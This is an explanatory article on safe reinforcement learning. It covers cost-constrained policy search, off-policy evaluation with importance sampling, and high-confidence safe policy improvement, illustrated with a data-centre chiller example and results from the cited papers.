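# Safety-constrained policy evaluation and safe policy improvement in reinforcement learning

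## Background: policies, costs and the policy that collects the data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program chooses a series of actions and receives a numerical reward after each. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible. A policy is a rule for choosing the actions. Safe reinforcement learning also considers harm, such as damaged equipment, injured people, or a worse service than the one already in place. *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2024) uses the cooling system of a data centre as a motivating example. A controller reads the sensors and adjusts the chillers, pumps and water temperatures. The reward is higher when the plant consumes less electricity, but the servers overheat if the controller cuts the cooling too far.

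The operator of such a plant can ask which controller to run. An operator who already has a particular controller can instead ask how good it is, and which controllers may run on the real plant during its evaluation.

Policy improvement looks for a new policy, and a safety requirement rules out some of the policies it could return. Policy evaluation estimates the average reward that one given policy would earn, so that policy stays fixed. The data can be collected with a different, temporary policy, and the safety requirement applies to that one.

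Chen and colleagues use the cooling system only as an illustration; their experiments use simulated grids and robots. The facts about the real system are also somewhat uncertain. They give the saving as 40% and cite Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, who took the number from an earlier source. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), critics faulted the original claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. Gamble and Gao (2018), in Google's own account, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, put the average saving at around 30% after the system took direct control. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source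 that rules out predictive control, which plans ahead using a model of the plant. These doubts do not change the operator's two questions. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, are a better source on how such a controller works, because they ran one in two commercial facilities and described it fully.

### The decision problem

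The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ for moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. It also has a distribution over starting states and a horizon $T$, the number of steps in one episode. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the controller of Luo and colleagues, a state is a list of 50 sensor measurements, an action is a list of 12 settings, a step lasts five minutes, and the reward is minus the energy used in that step. They concede that their sensor readings do not strictly have the Markov property, and that the same is true of most applications.

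A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(a|s)$ to each action in each state. In an episode the policy draws an action $A_t$ in state $S_t$, the environment returns a reward $R_{t+1}$ and a new state, and this repeats until step $T$. The return is the total reward of the episode, $G = R_1 + \dots + R_T$. The value of the policy is its expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T].$$

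Because the horizon is finite, the sum is finite too, and there is no need to discount later rewards.

Researchers represent harm with a second signal, a cost $c(s,a) \ge 0$. In the cooling case, it could be the number of degrees by which a temperature exceeds its limit. The expected total cost of a policy, $J^c(\pi)$, is defined like its value, with costs in place of rewards. Subtracting a penalty for overheating from the reward instead would require someone to say how many kilowatt-hours one degree is worth, and Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get such numbers from the people who ran the buildings. An MDP with a cost and a limit on it is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and searching for its best policy is one way to answer the operator's first question.

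$J^c(\pi)$ is an average, so a policy with a low expected cost may still occasionally overheat the plant. Some authors define no separate cost and treat a drop in reward as the harm. They call a policy safe if its value is not too far below that of a policy already in use.

### Target, behaviour and baseline

Policies play three roles in this literature. The target policy, $\pi$, is the fixed policy whose value we want to know. The behaviour policy, $\mu$, runs and collects the data. The baseline policy, $\pi_0$, is an existing policy that people accept as safe and compare others against. In Google's data centres, the natural baseline is the set of on-site rules and heuristics that, as Gamble and Gao describe, take over whenever the operators switch off the AI controller.

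One policy can fill two of these roles. If an operator tests a new controller by running it, that controller is both the target and the behaviour policy. If the operator has only logs from the old rules, those rules are both the behaviour policy and the baseline. If the operator wants to know how well the old rules perform, they are both the baseline and the target. In *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison*, Wan, Kveton and Song (2022) take a target and a safe baseline as given and design a third policy to gather the data.

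On-policy evaluation means running the target policy and averaging the returns. The trial by Luo and colleagues was close to this. For three months at each site, they alternated daily between their controller and the existing rule-based one. They discarded the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. Their controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. But they retrained it every day on the newest data, so these figures describe a succession of policies rather than the value of one fixed target policy.

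Off-policy evaluation means estimating the value of a target policy $\pi$ from data collected by a different policy $\mu$. It is useful partly because $\pi$ may be too risky to run; Wan and colleagues remark that safety concerns typically forbid deploying it directly. The data can be logged or newly collected. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation* that the standard form of the problem starts from logged data and looks for a better estimator, while a newer line of work chooses the behaviour policy $\mu$ first and then runs it. A safety constraint on $\mu$ only makes sense in the newer work, because logged data have already been collected.

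### Importance sampling

Data from $\mu$ contain the various actions in the wrong proportions for judging $\pi$. Importance sampling corrects this by weighting each observation with the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}.$$

An action that $\pi$ favours more than $\mu$ does gets a weight above 1, and an action that $\pi$ favours less gets a weight below 1. For an episode of a single step in state $s$, the weighted reward is right on average:

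$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\left[\rho\, r(s,a)\right] = \sum_a \mu(a|s)\,\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}\,r(s,a) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,r(s,a).$$

The right-hand side is the expected reward under $\pi$. Statisticians call an estimator with this property unbiased.

Suppose a plant can meet the next hour's demand with one chiller, using 10 units of energy, or with two, using 20. The reward is minus the energy used. The target policy picks one chiller with probability 0.8, so its value is $0.8 \times (-10) + 0.2 \times (-20) = -12$. The behaviour policy picks each option with probability 0.5. An hour with one chiller has weight $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$ and a weighted reward of −16, and an hour with two has weight $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$ and a weighted reward of −8. The weighted rewards average −12, which is the target policy's value.

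Over several steps the correct weight for a whole episode is its probability under $\pi$ divided by its probability under $\mu$. The transition probabilities appear in both and cancel, leaving the product of the action ratios, so the calculation needs no model of the plant. The plain estimator multiplies the entire return by this product. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, pointed out that this is wasteful, because the weight on a reward should not depend on what happens after it. In their per-decision estimator each reward carries only the ratios up to its own step. For a whole episode it reads

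$$\hat G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left( \prod_{k=0}^{t} \frac{\pi(A_k|S_k)}{\mu(A_k|S_k)} \right) R_{t+1}.$$

This estimator is also unbiased, which one can show by working backwards from the last step. The one-step argument applies directly there. At the step before, the weighted remainder of the episode already has the right average, so one can treat it as part of the reward and apply the same argument again, and so on back to the first step.

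All of this relies on a condition called coverage. If $\pi$ sometimes takes an action that $\mu$ never takes, reweighting the data cannot make up for the missing action. In the chiller example, a behaviour policy that always runs one chiller gives every hour the weight 0.8 and the score −8. The estimate stays at −8 however long the trial lasts, though the true value is −12. The classic condition therefore allows $\mu(a|s) = 0$ only where $\pi(a|s) = 0$. Chen and colleagues use a looser one, which also lets $\mu$ skip an action if $\pi(a|s)\,q_\pi(s,a) = 0$, where $q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Leaving out an action whose expected return is zero doesn't change the sum.

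Coverage fails easily in practice. Luo and colleagues had less than a year of logs from the old deterministic, rule-based controller, and many of its actions never varied. A model they trained on such data often ignored the actions and predicted energy use from the state alone. Importance sampling would have done no better, since logs from a deterministic behaviour policy contain no evidence about actions it never takes.

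### Bias, variance and the number of episodes

The bias of an estimator is the gap between its average and the true value. Its variance is the average squared distance between a single estimate and that average. The mean squared error combines them:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

The policy that always runs one chiller gives an estimate with no variance and a bias of 4, so its mean squared error stays at 16 however many hours it runs. Running the target policy gives an unbiased estimate with a variance of $0.8 \times 2^2 + 0.2 \times 8^2 = 16$ after one hour, so its mean squared error is also 16. But averaging over $n$ independent episodes divides the variance by $n$, so after 100 hours the target policy's mean squared error is 0.16.

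An unbiased estimate can still have high variance. If the behaviour policy runs two chillers with probability 0.9, an hour with one chiller now has weight 8 and counts as −80, while an hour with two counts as about −4.4. The average is still −12, but the variance rises from 16 to about 514. The number of episodes needed for a given standard error (the typical size of the error in the average) is the single-episode variance divided by the square of that standard error. For a standard error of 0.5, the operator needs 64 hours of on-policy data, or more than 2,000 hours of data from this behaviour policy. The variance can be far higher for longer episodes. A day of five-minute steps contains 288 ratios, and if each is 1.1, their product is roughly 800 billion.

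By the same rule, halving the variance halves the number of episodes needed, so a test that would have taken 200 days takes 100. This matters on a real plant, where a million steps at five minutes each take nine and a half years. A well-chosen behaviour policy can bring the variance below that of running the target policy itself. Some estimators accept a small bias in exchange for stability. One is weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights and which Precup and colleagues describe as often faster and more stable in practice. For unbiased estimators the mean squared error equals the variance, so work on choosing the behaviour policy mostly treats accuracy and low variance as the same goal.

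### What the word "safe" describes

The word "safe" in a method's description may refer to the final policy, the policies run during learning, or the policy run to collect evaluation data.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes algorithms that aim to satisfy the safety constraint only after they converge, and may violate it before then, from algorithms that guarantee it throughout training. Learning from a fixed dataset is trivially safe during training because nothing runs on the real system, but the resulting policy may still be harmful. Safe policy improvement addresses this danger by requiring that, with high probability, the new policy be no worse than the baseline by more than a stated margin. In the cooling trial, there was almost no distinction between learning and delivery, because each day's controller was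 both the delivered product and a step in the learning.

Neither category fits policy evaluation, where the target policy stays fixed and the behaviour policy is used only temporarily, to collect data. Safety here means limiting what happens to the plant during data collection. Wan and colleagues require the behaviour policy's value to be at least a chosen fraction of the baseline's. *SaVeR* (2024) similarly requires the expected return during data collection to stay close to the baseline's. Chen and colleagues instead limit the behaviour policy's expected cost to a chosen multiple of the target policy's. A behaviour policy can meet any of these limits even when the target policy should not be deployed.

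## Finding the best policy under a cost limit

With a limit $d$ on expected cost, solving a CMDP means finding the policy that achieves

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^c(\pi) \le d.$$

A policy that respects the limit is called feasible. When there are few states and the transition probabilities are known, linear programming can find the best feasible policy exactly (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017, *Constrained Policy Optimization*). Most research concerns problems that are too large for this or have unknown transition probabilities.

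A cost limit can make it optimal to act at random. The plant uses 10 units of energy an hour with one chiller and 20 with two. Suppose one chiller lets the room overheat by 2 degrees, two prevent any overheating, and the operator allows 1 degree on average. A policy that runs one chiller with probability $p$, and two otherwise, has value $10p - 20$ and expected cost $2p$. The best feasible choice is $p = 0.5$, with a value of −15. Always running one chiller breaks the limit, and always running two lowers the value to −20.

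### A price on cost

The Lagrangian method replaces the limit with a price. It works with the function

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J^c(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

where $\lambda$ is the amount of reward that one unit of cost is worth. The learner runs its current policy $\pi_k$ and measures the average reward and cost. It then improves the policy as in ordinary reinforcement learning, with reward minus $\lambda$ times cost in place of the reward. Finally it adjusts the price,

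$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J^c(\pi_k) - d)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment, and starts again. The price rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while there is room to spare. Nobody has to say in advance how many kilowatt-hours a degree is worth.

In the chiller example the right price is 5, because running one chiller instead of two saves 10 units of energy and adds 2 degrees. Suppose the price starts at 0, $\eta$ is 2, and the learner finds the best policy for each price. At prices of 0, 2 and 4 it runs one chiller, and overheating is twice the limit for three rounds. The price then reaches 6, the learner switches to two chillers, and overheating stops. The price falls back to 4, the learner returns to one chiller, and the price keeps alternating between 6 and 4. The average cost over many rounds approaches the limit, but no single round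 uses the correct policy. Practical learners change their policies gradually, which makes the jumps smaller but adds a second delay because the policy also takes time to respond to each new price.

The violations occur because a penalty on cost that starts too low rises only after the policy has broken the limit. When Achiam and colleagues started the penalty at 1,000 on two simple simulated tasks, the learner respected the limit but could earn substantially less reward. A harder task rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and charged a cost for leaving a narrower safe area. The Lagrangian learner roughly kept to the limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and the cost rose faster than the penalty. Fixed penalties did worse on this task. With a penalty of 1 the robot incurred enormous costs, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any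 reward.

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, tackle the delay directly. They add a correction to the price that takes effect as soon as the policy breaks the limit:

$$\lambda_{\text{effective}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\,g)}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2}, \qquad g = J^c(\pi) - d.$$

Here $g$ is the size of the violation, $\nabla g$ is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and $\alpha$ is a chosen strength between 0 and 1. When the cost is very sensitive to the parameters, the gradient is large and the correction is small, which avoids overshooting. The correction becomes zero once the cost is back under the limit, so it doesn't change the solutions of the original problem.

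CSPO was tested on nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. On the four navigation tasks, it had the highest final return of any method that stayed within the limit. It did less well on HalfCheetah, a running task, where its return was about 2,008 and an older method, FOCOPS, reached 2,871 within the same limit. CSPO still breaks the limit during training, and its improvement over a standard Lagrangian method is mainly in how long violations last. On the PointGoal navigation task, it took 3.1 training epochs to recover instead of 7.1, and averaged 66 violations per run instead of 112. On PointButton, another navigation task, it also recovered faster but had more violations, 104 against 83.

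### Limiting the size of each change

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), by Achiam and colleagues, recomputes the weight on the cost (the Lagrange multiplier) from scratch at every update and limits how far the policy can move. Each new policy must stay within a trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one that estimates from data collected with the current policy remain reliable. CPO adapted this idea from trust region policy optimization, an earlier method for problems without cost limits, and many later methods build on CPO.

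Their episodes have no fixed end, so they discount the future: a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times its size, for some $\gamma$ below 1. Each update begins with data from the current policy $\pi_k$. From these the learner estimates the advantage $A^{\pi_k}(s,a)$, which is how much more return action $a$ brings in state $s$ than the average action of $\pi_k$ does. It then approximates the value of a candidate policy $\pi$ by the surrogate

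$$J(\pi) \approx J(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \pi_k,\ a\sim\pi}\left[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right].$$

The surrogate evaluates the candidate policy's actions in the states that the old policy visits. The approximation is good when the two policies are similar, because they then visit similar states. A second surrogate approximates the candidate's cost in the same way.

A neural network policy has thousands of parameters or more, which we can collect in a vector $\theta$. For small changes, Achiam and colleagues replace both surrogates with straight-line approximations, which turns the update into

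$$\max_\theta\ g_r^\top(\theta-\theta_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^c(\pi_k) - d + b^\top(\theta-\theta_k) \le 0, \quad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^\top H(\theta-\theta_k)\le\delta.$$

The vectors $g_r$ and $b$ are the gradients of reward and cost. The last condition keeps the new policy inside the trust region. It approximates a limit $\delta$ on the average KL divergence, which measures how much two policies' action probabilities differ. With a single cost limit, the solution has an explicit formula. The learner then checks the proposed step against its data and shortens it if the surrogate cost is too high. If no step inside the trust region meets the cost limit, the learner takes a step chosen only to reduce cost.

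Achiam and colleagues prove how far an exact solution of the surrogate problem can exceed the limit:

$$J^c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. With a discount of 0.99 and a step size $\delta$ of 0.01, the second term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. If no step costs more than 1, the total discounted cost of any policy is at most 100, so the bound gives no information once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 0.07. To guarantee an overshoot of at most 1 when $\epsilon = 1$, $\delta$ would have to be about $5 \times 10^{-9}$, which would make learning extremely slow. The bound also doesn't account for sampling error or the error of the linear approximations.

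In the original experiments, CPO did far better than this worst case and held the cost close to the limit through most of training. In later tests by Belouadah and colleagues, it exceeded the limit of 25, finishing with a cost of 26.9 on PointGoal, 27.4 on CarGoal and 33.3 on CarButton. Each CPO update aims to satisfy the constraint, but the resulting policy can still be infeasible.

### What each kind of limit leaves unprotected

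Because $J^c$ is an average, a policy meets a limit of 25 even if its cost is 2,500 in one episode out of 100 and zero in the rest. Wachi and colleagues compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint. The table shows four types, where $C$ is the total cost of an episode and $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$.

| Type of limit | Requirement | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}[C]\le d$ | Rare episodes with enormous costs |
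| Probability of a high total | $P(C>\ell)\le\varepsilon$ | Any size of excess in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes |
| Expected cost at every step | $\mathbb{E}[c_t]\le\xi$ for all $t$ | Rare spikes, at any step |
| Certain limit at every step | $c_t\le\xi$ with probability 1, for all $t$ | Costs just under $\xi$ for the whole episode |

The strictest of these limits can be impossible to meet. If a chiller sometimes fails without warning, there may be no policy that is certain to keep the temperature under its limit. No limit protects against harm that the cost function does not measure.

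One constraint can sometimes be used in place of another. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states, so limiting that expected number to 0.02 also keeps the probability at or below 2%. But the substitute can be too strict. A policy with a 1% chance of entering an unsafe state and staying there for ten steps has an expected count of 0.1, which is five times the limit, even though its probability of entering an unsafe state is below the 2% limit.

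Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, make a similar trade. Their method, Canary, extends CPO to limits of the form $P(C>\ell)\le\varepsilon$. It relies on Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large value using only the mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the total cost. For $m<\ell$,

$$P(C \ge \ell) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\ell-m)^2}.$$

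Requiring the right-hand side to be at most $\varepsilon$ gives $(\ell-m)^2 \ge (1/\varepsilon-1)\,\sigma^2$. For a 2% limit the factor is 49, so the average cost must be at least seven standard deviations below $\ell$. If costs were normally distributed, about two standard deviations would be enough. But in two of the three test tasks, assuming normality would have understated the risk by factors of tens of thousands and about two million.

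They trained each method 30 times per task and counted a run as safe if the probability of exceeding the cost limit averaged at most 2% over the second half of training. Canary was safe in 100%, 87% and 87% of runs on the three tasks. CPO, which was given a cost of 1 for each episode over the limit and 0 otherwise, was safe in 0%, 0% and 7%. However, Canary earned less reward. On the first task, in which a simulated robot must run on a limited battery, it earned 81, against 203 for CPO and 1,321 for a learner with no cost limit. On the second, CVaR-CPO, which limits the average cost of the worst 2% of episodes, was safe as often as Canary and earned more (6.4 against 4.0). Canary is therefore a cautious choice for strict limits, but not always the best one. Because the count ignores the first half of training, it doesn't show how safe each method is early on.

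### Limits that hold throughout learning

A limit on the final policy alone, $J^c(\pi_{\text{final}})\le d$, may be enough if all learning takes place in a simulator. On a real plant, the limit has to cover the intermediate policies too.

The clearest case comes from bandits, decision problems with a single state in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it does not know. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that wants to try new strategies while keeping its revenue close to what its present strategy would bring. The present strategy is the baseline, with an average reward of $r_0$ per round. If $r_s$ is the average reward of the option chosen in round $s$, they require that, with high probability,

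$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} r_s \ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,t\,r_0 \qquad \text{for every round } t.$$

Suppose the baseline earns 10 a round, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and a new option might earn nothing. The learner cannot try the new option in the first round, because the total could be 0 and the requirement is 9. After nine rounds of the baseline, the total is 90, which is also the requirement for round ten, so the learner can try the new option once. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it would have to wait for 99 rounds. The algorithm picks the option that looks best on an optimistic estimate, but plays the baseline instead if a pessimistic estimate shows the running total falling below the requirement. Because the total carries over, good early results allow more experiments later. *SaVeR* applies the same kind of running total to data collection for evaluation.

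*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires $J^c(\pi_n)\le d$ for the policy of every episode $n$, so staying below the limit in some episodes does not permit exceeding it in others. The learner models how the system moves from state to state, and many such models are consistent with the data. Checking a policy against the worst of them is generally intractable, so the learner draws a finite number of sample models. With enough samples, at least one is very likely to be close to the real system. For that sample, the predicted and true expected costs of any policy differ by at most a known margin $\Delta$. The learner therefore accepts a policy only if its predicted cost is at most $d-\Delta$ in every sample. An accepted policy has then passed the test in the close sample, whichever one that is, so its true expected cost is at most $d$.

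The proof requires enough prior knowledge to ensure that at least one policy is safe, with some margin, under every model that is plausible at the start. Otherwise, even the first episode could exceed the cost limit. The learner is also restricted to policies connected to the known safe ones by a continuous path of safe policies, so it may never find a better policy that lies beyond an unsafe region.

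In simulations of a pendulum and a cart-pole, the method stayed within the limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit on both tasks. For speed, the main simulations used a sampling scheme that the proof does not cover. The team also trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around a stack of tyres, with the energy lost in collisions as the cost. They first collected 25,000 transitions with a safe but mediocre policy. Over the next 75 episodes, the car improved on that policy and stayed within the cost limit, while the average-model version had higher costs. This result, from three training runs, is encouraging, but the theorems do not apply to the car's software, which used five neural networks as its sample models.

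Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, also want every intermediate policy to stay within the cost limit, and observe that both Lagrangian methods and practical versions of CPO can fail to do this. Their update stays as close as possible to the direction that most improves reward, while keeping the predicted rise in cost, plus an allowance for curvature, within a set multiple of the room left under the limit. They calculate how many episodes of data are enough for an update to turn one safe policy into another with a chosen probability, which the user can raise by collecting more data before each update.

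All these limits apply to policies that run while the learner is still gathering data. When the data are fixed, the usual safety requirement is a guarantee relative to the baseline policy.

### Policy evaluation inside the search

Every method in this section evaluates policies during its search. A Lagrangian learner evaluates $\pi_k$ on-policy because it needs $J^c(\pi_k)$ to adjust the Lagrange multiplier. A conservative bandit algorithm maintains upper and lower estimates of each option's reward. CPO has to evaluate candidates it has never run. Achiam and colleagues describe full off-policy evaluation as challenging and use their surrogates instead. Mestres and colleagues do use off-policy estimates, so that they can reuse data from earlier policies in the current update. Vignola and colleagues evaluate each candidate in the sample models.

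Whether a method works can depend on how accurate these estimates are. At a 2% limit, only about 20 of 1,000 episodes have too high a cost, and the typical error in the estimated probability is 22% of its true value. This relative error grows as the limit becomes stricter. Canary uses the mean and variance because every episode with a non-zero cost contributes to them. Tangri and Calliess show that, when such episodes are common, the relative error of their estimates stays bounded however strict the limit is.

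But the search uses these estimates only to choose the next policy. Once the policy changes, the old policy's value matters only as a starting point for the next step, and the search can abandon any policy that exceeds the cost limit. An operator who wants to know the value of one particular policy cannot use the value of a different one. In the chiller example, the target policy runs one chiller with probability $p=0.8$, has a value of −12, and overheats the room by 1.6 degrees on average. The constrained search rejects it and returns the best policy within the limit, which has $p=0.5$ and a value of −15. That value is not an estimate of the target's value.

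## Improving on an existing policy with high confidence

An operator who has only logs from the present controller cannot try out new ones while looking for something better. Safe policy improvement (SPI) means computing, from a fixed dataset, a policy $\pi$ such that

$$P\bigl(J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_0) - \zeta\bigr) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the baseline, $\zeta$ is the largest drop in value that the operator will tolerate, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of a larger drop. With $\zeta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the new controller has at most a 5% chance of using over half a unit more energy per hour than the old one. Returning the baseline always satisfies the condition, so SPI methods are also designed to make the new policy's value as high as possible.

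The definition concerns only reward, not cost, and a policy may look better only because the logs contain a few lucky episodes. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, call safety in reinforcement learning an "overloaded term" and restrict it to uncertainty about the environment's rewards and transition probabilities. Choosing the wrong policy is harmful when the error lasts, and they give the examples of software on many devices that nobody can patch quickly and crop management, where results take years.

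In the chiller example, suppose the baseline is the best policy within the cost limit. It runs one chiller half the time and has a value of −15. Always running one chiller has a value of −10, so that policy is a safe improvement even with $\zeta = 0$, although it overheats the room by 2 degrees, twice the limit.

The probability in the definition has two readings. The frequentist reading treats the dataset as random, so if the operator repeated the whole procedure with fresh logs, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the repetitions would return a policy that performs too poorly. Laroche and colleagues use a Bayesian reading, which treats the dataset as fixed and defines the probability as the share of still-plausible environments in which the new policy would perform well enough.

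### A lower bound from another policy's data

High-confidence off-policy evaluation is one way to check a new policy without running it. It uses data collected by other policies to compute a lower bound on the new policy's value that holds with a chosen probability. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) rescales all returns to lie between 0 and 1 and weights each episode's return by importance sampling.

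The difficulty is the long upper tail of the weighted returns. In a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, 100,000 episodes of up to 20 steps gave an average weighted return of 0.191. The largest observed was about 316, and the largest possible was over a billion. The Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, a common way to bound an average, subtracts a margin proportional to the largest possible value from the sample average. Here it gives a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000, although the true average cannot be negative.

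Thomas and colleagues solve this by cutting every weighted return down to at most some threshold $c$. Cutting can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the average of the cut returns is also one for the original returns. If $\bar Y$ and $V$ are the sample mean and variance of the $n$ cut returns, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J(\pi) \ \ge\ \bar Y - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} - \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

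A high threshold $c$ makes the second term large, and a low one discards too much of the return. They choose $c$ using one twentieth of the data and compute the bound from the rest, because the proof requires a threshold that does not depend on the data in the bound. In the mountain-car test, the best threshold was around 100 and the lower bound was 0.154, compared with 0.055 from the best of the three older inequalities they tried.

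Rescaling the returns so that they cannot be negative also keeps the lower bound valid when the behaviour policy never takes some actions, because omitting those actions can only make the estimate too low. In the earlier example, the behaviour policy always ran one chiller, and the estimate for the target policy was −8, above its true value of −12. If the return is instead 30 minus the energy used, the same data give an estimate of 16, below the true value of 18. The bound may still be too low to be useful.

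A lower bound on a policy's value is enough to decide whether the policy meets a minimum, but it is a poor estimate of that value because it is too low by design.

### One candidate, one test

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a policy improvement method built on these bounds. The user chooses a minimum value and a risk $\delta$, and the algorithm must return a policy whose value is below the minimum with probability at most $\delta$. Setting the minimum to $J(\pi_0)-\zeta$ gives the SPI condition. In the paper's experiments, the minimum was an estimate of the initial policy's value, so the guarantee holds relative to that estimate.

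The algorithm puts one fifth of the episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set. It searches the training set for a single candidate, the policy with the highest estimated value among those it predicts will pass the test. It then uses the test set to compute a lower bound on the candidate's value. If the bound reaches the minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the operator keeps the baseline.

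Suppose the chiller plant has 125 hours of logs under the baseline, and the search yields a candidate policy that always runs one chiller. In the 100 test hours, an hour with one chiller has weight 2 and counts as −20, and an hour with two has weight 0 and counts as 0. The average is about −10 with a standard error of 1, so a t-test gives a 95% lower bound of about −11.7. This is well above −15, so the algorithm returns the policy that overheats the room.

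Splitting the data prevents the multiple comparisons problem. A single test wrongly passes a bad policy with probability at most $\delta$. If the algorithm tested two policies on the same data and returned either one that passed, the risk could reach $2\delta$. A search may consider thousands of policies. If just 100 of them are bad, the tests are independent and $\delta = 0.05$, the chance that at least one bad policy passes could be as high as 99.4%. With the split, the search can examine any number of policies on the training set without raising this risk, because the algorithm evaluates only one of them on the test set.

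With a small training set, a candidate can still look excellent on it and then fail the test. To make this less likely, Thomas and colleagues also offer a version that mixes the candidate with the initial policy. If the mixture is half and half and the initial policy takes an action with probability 0.4, the new probability must lie between 0.2 and 0.7. Cross-validation sets the proportions by repeatedly holding out part of the training set for checking.

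"High Confidence Policy Improvement" compares three ways to compute a lower bound on a policy's expected return. It measures their error rates on samples of 20 to 2,000 numbers from a distribution with a heavy upper tail, like that of importance-weighted returns, with an allowed error rate of 5%.

| Lower bound | Additional assumption | Error rate over 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration inequality (the cut-off method) | None | Zero |
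| Student's t-test | The sample average is normally distributed | Below 5% for small samples, then close to 5% |
| Bootstrap | Resampling the data shows how the average varies | About 5% at all sample sizes |

The concentration inequality is very conservative, so more data is needed before a good policy can be accepted. The bootstrap, which resamples the data 2,000 times with replacement, has an error rate just under the permitted level. But the t-test and the bootstrap can exceed that level on some distributions, so Thomas and colleagues call the algorithm only "semi-safe" when it uses them. All three bounds also assume that the environment stays the same, so logs from a mild winter can't guarantee how a policy will perform in a hot summer.

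In the full mountain-car problem, the algorithm with the concentration inequality never changed the policy when given 50 episodes. It found improvements with 900 episodes, or with 400 when cross-validation chose the mixture. With 5,000 episodes, all three bounds led to an optimal policy.

### Using accepted policies to collect more data

Daedalus, the incremental version, repeats this procedure. The operator starts with the initial policy and keeps a list of accepted ones. In each round, the operator runs the listed policy with the highest predicted value, adds the new episodes to the data, tests a new candidate, and adds the candidate to the list if it passes. Data from better policies make it easier to verify still better ones. On mountain car, with 200 episodes and either the t-test or the bootstrap, a single round reached a normalised return of about 0.6, and repeated rounds reached 0.7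 to 0.86.

Thomas and colleagues tested the repeated version on mountain car, a 4×4 grid, and a simulation of online advertising based on data from a large company. The bootstrap version could guarantee improvements after as few as 50 episodes. The allowed error rate was 5%, but this version wrongly accepted a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases on mountain car and never on the other two problems. The advertising test had only ten trials, so the absence of errors there is weak evidence.

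These experiments used a variant that keeps old test data for later rounds. A test result influences which policy runs next and therefore the later candidates, which are then tested partly on the same data. The proof does not cover this reuse. Thomas and colleagues accept it because they expect the bias to be small compared with the conservatism of the concentration inequality, and because larger test sets help a great deal.

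The guarantee also weakens when the method is run repeatedly. The original paper put the probability of accepting at least one bad policy in $k$ rounds at no more than $2\delta$. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrects this bound to $k\delta$, capped at 1. At 5% per round, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds. An operator who wants to limit the total risk to 5% over 20 rounds would have to allow only 0.25% per round, which requires more data. Thomas notes that the true risk may be lower than $k\delta$, since the bound adds up the risks of the rounds.

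### Comparing both policies in the same model

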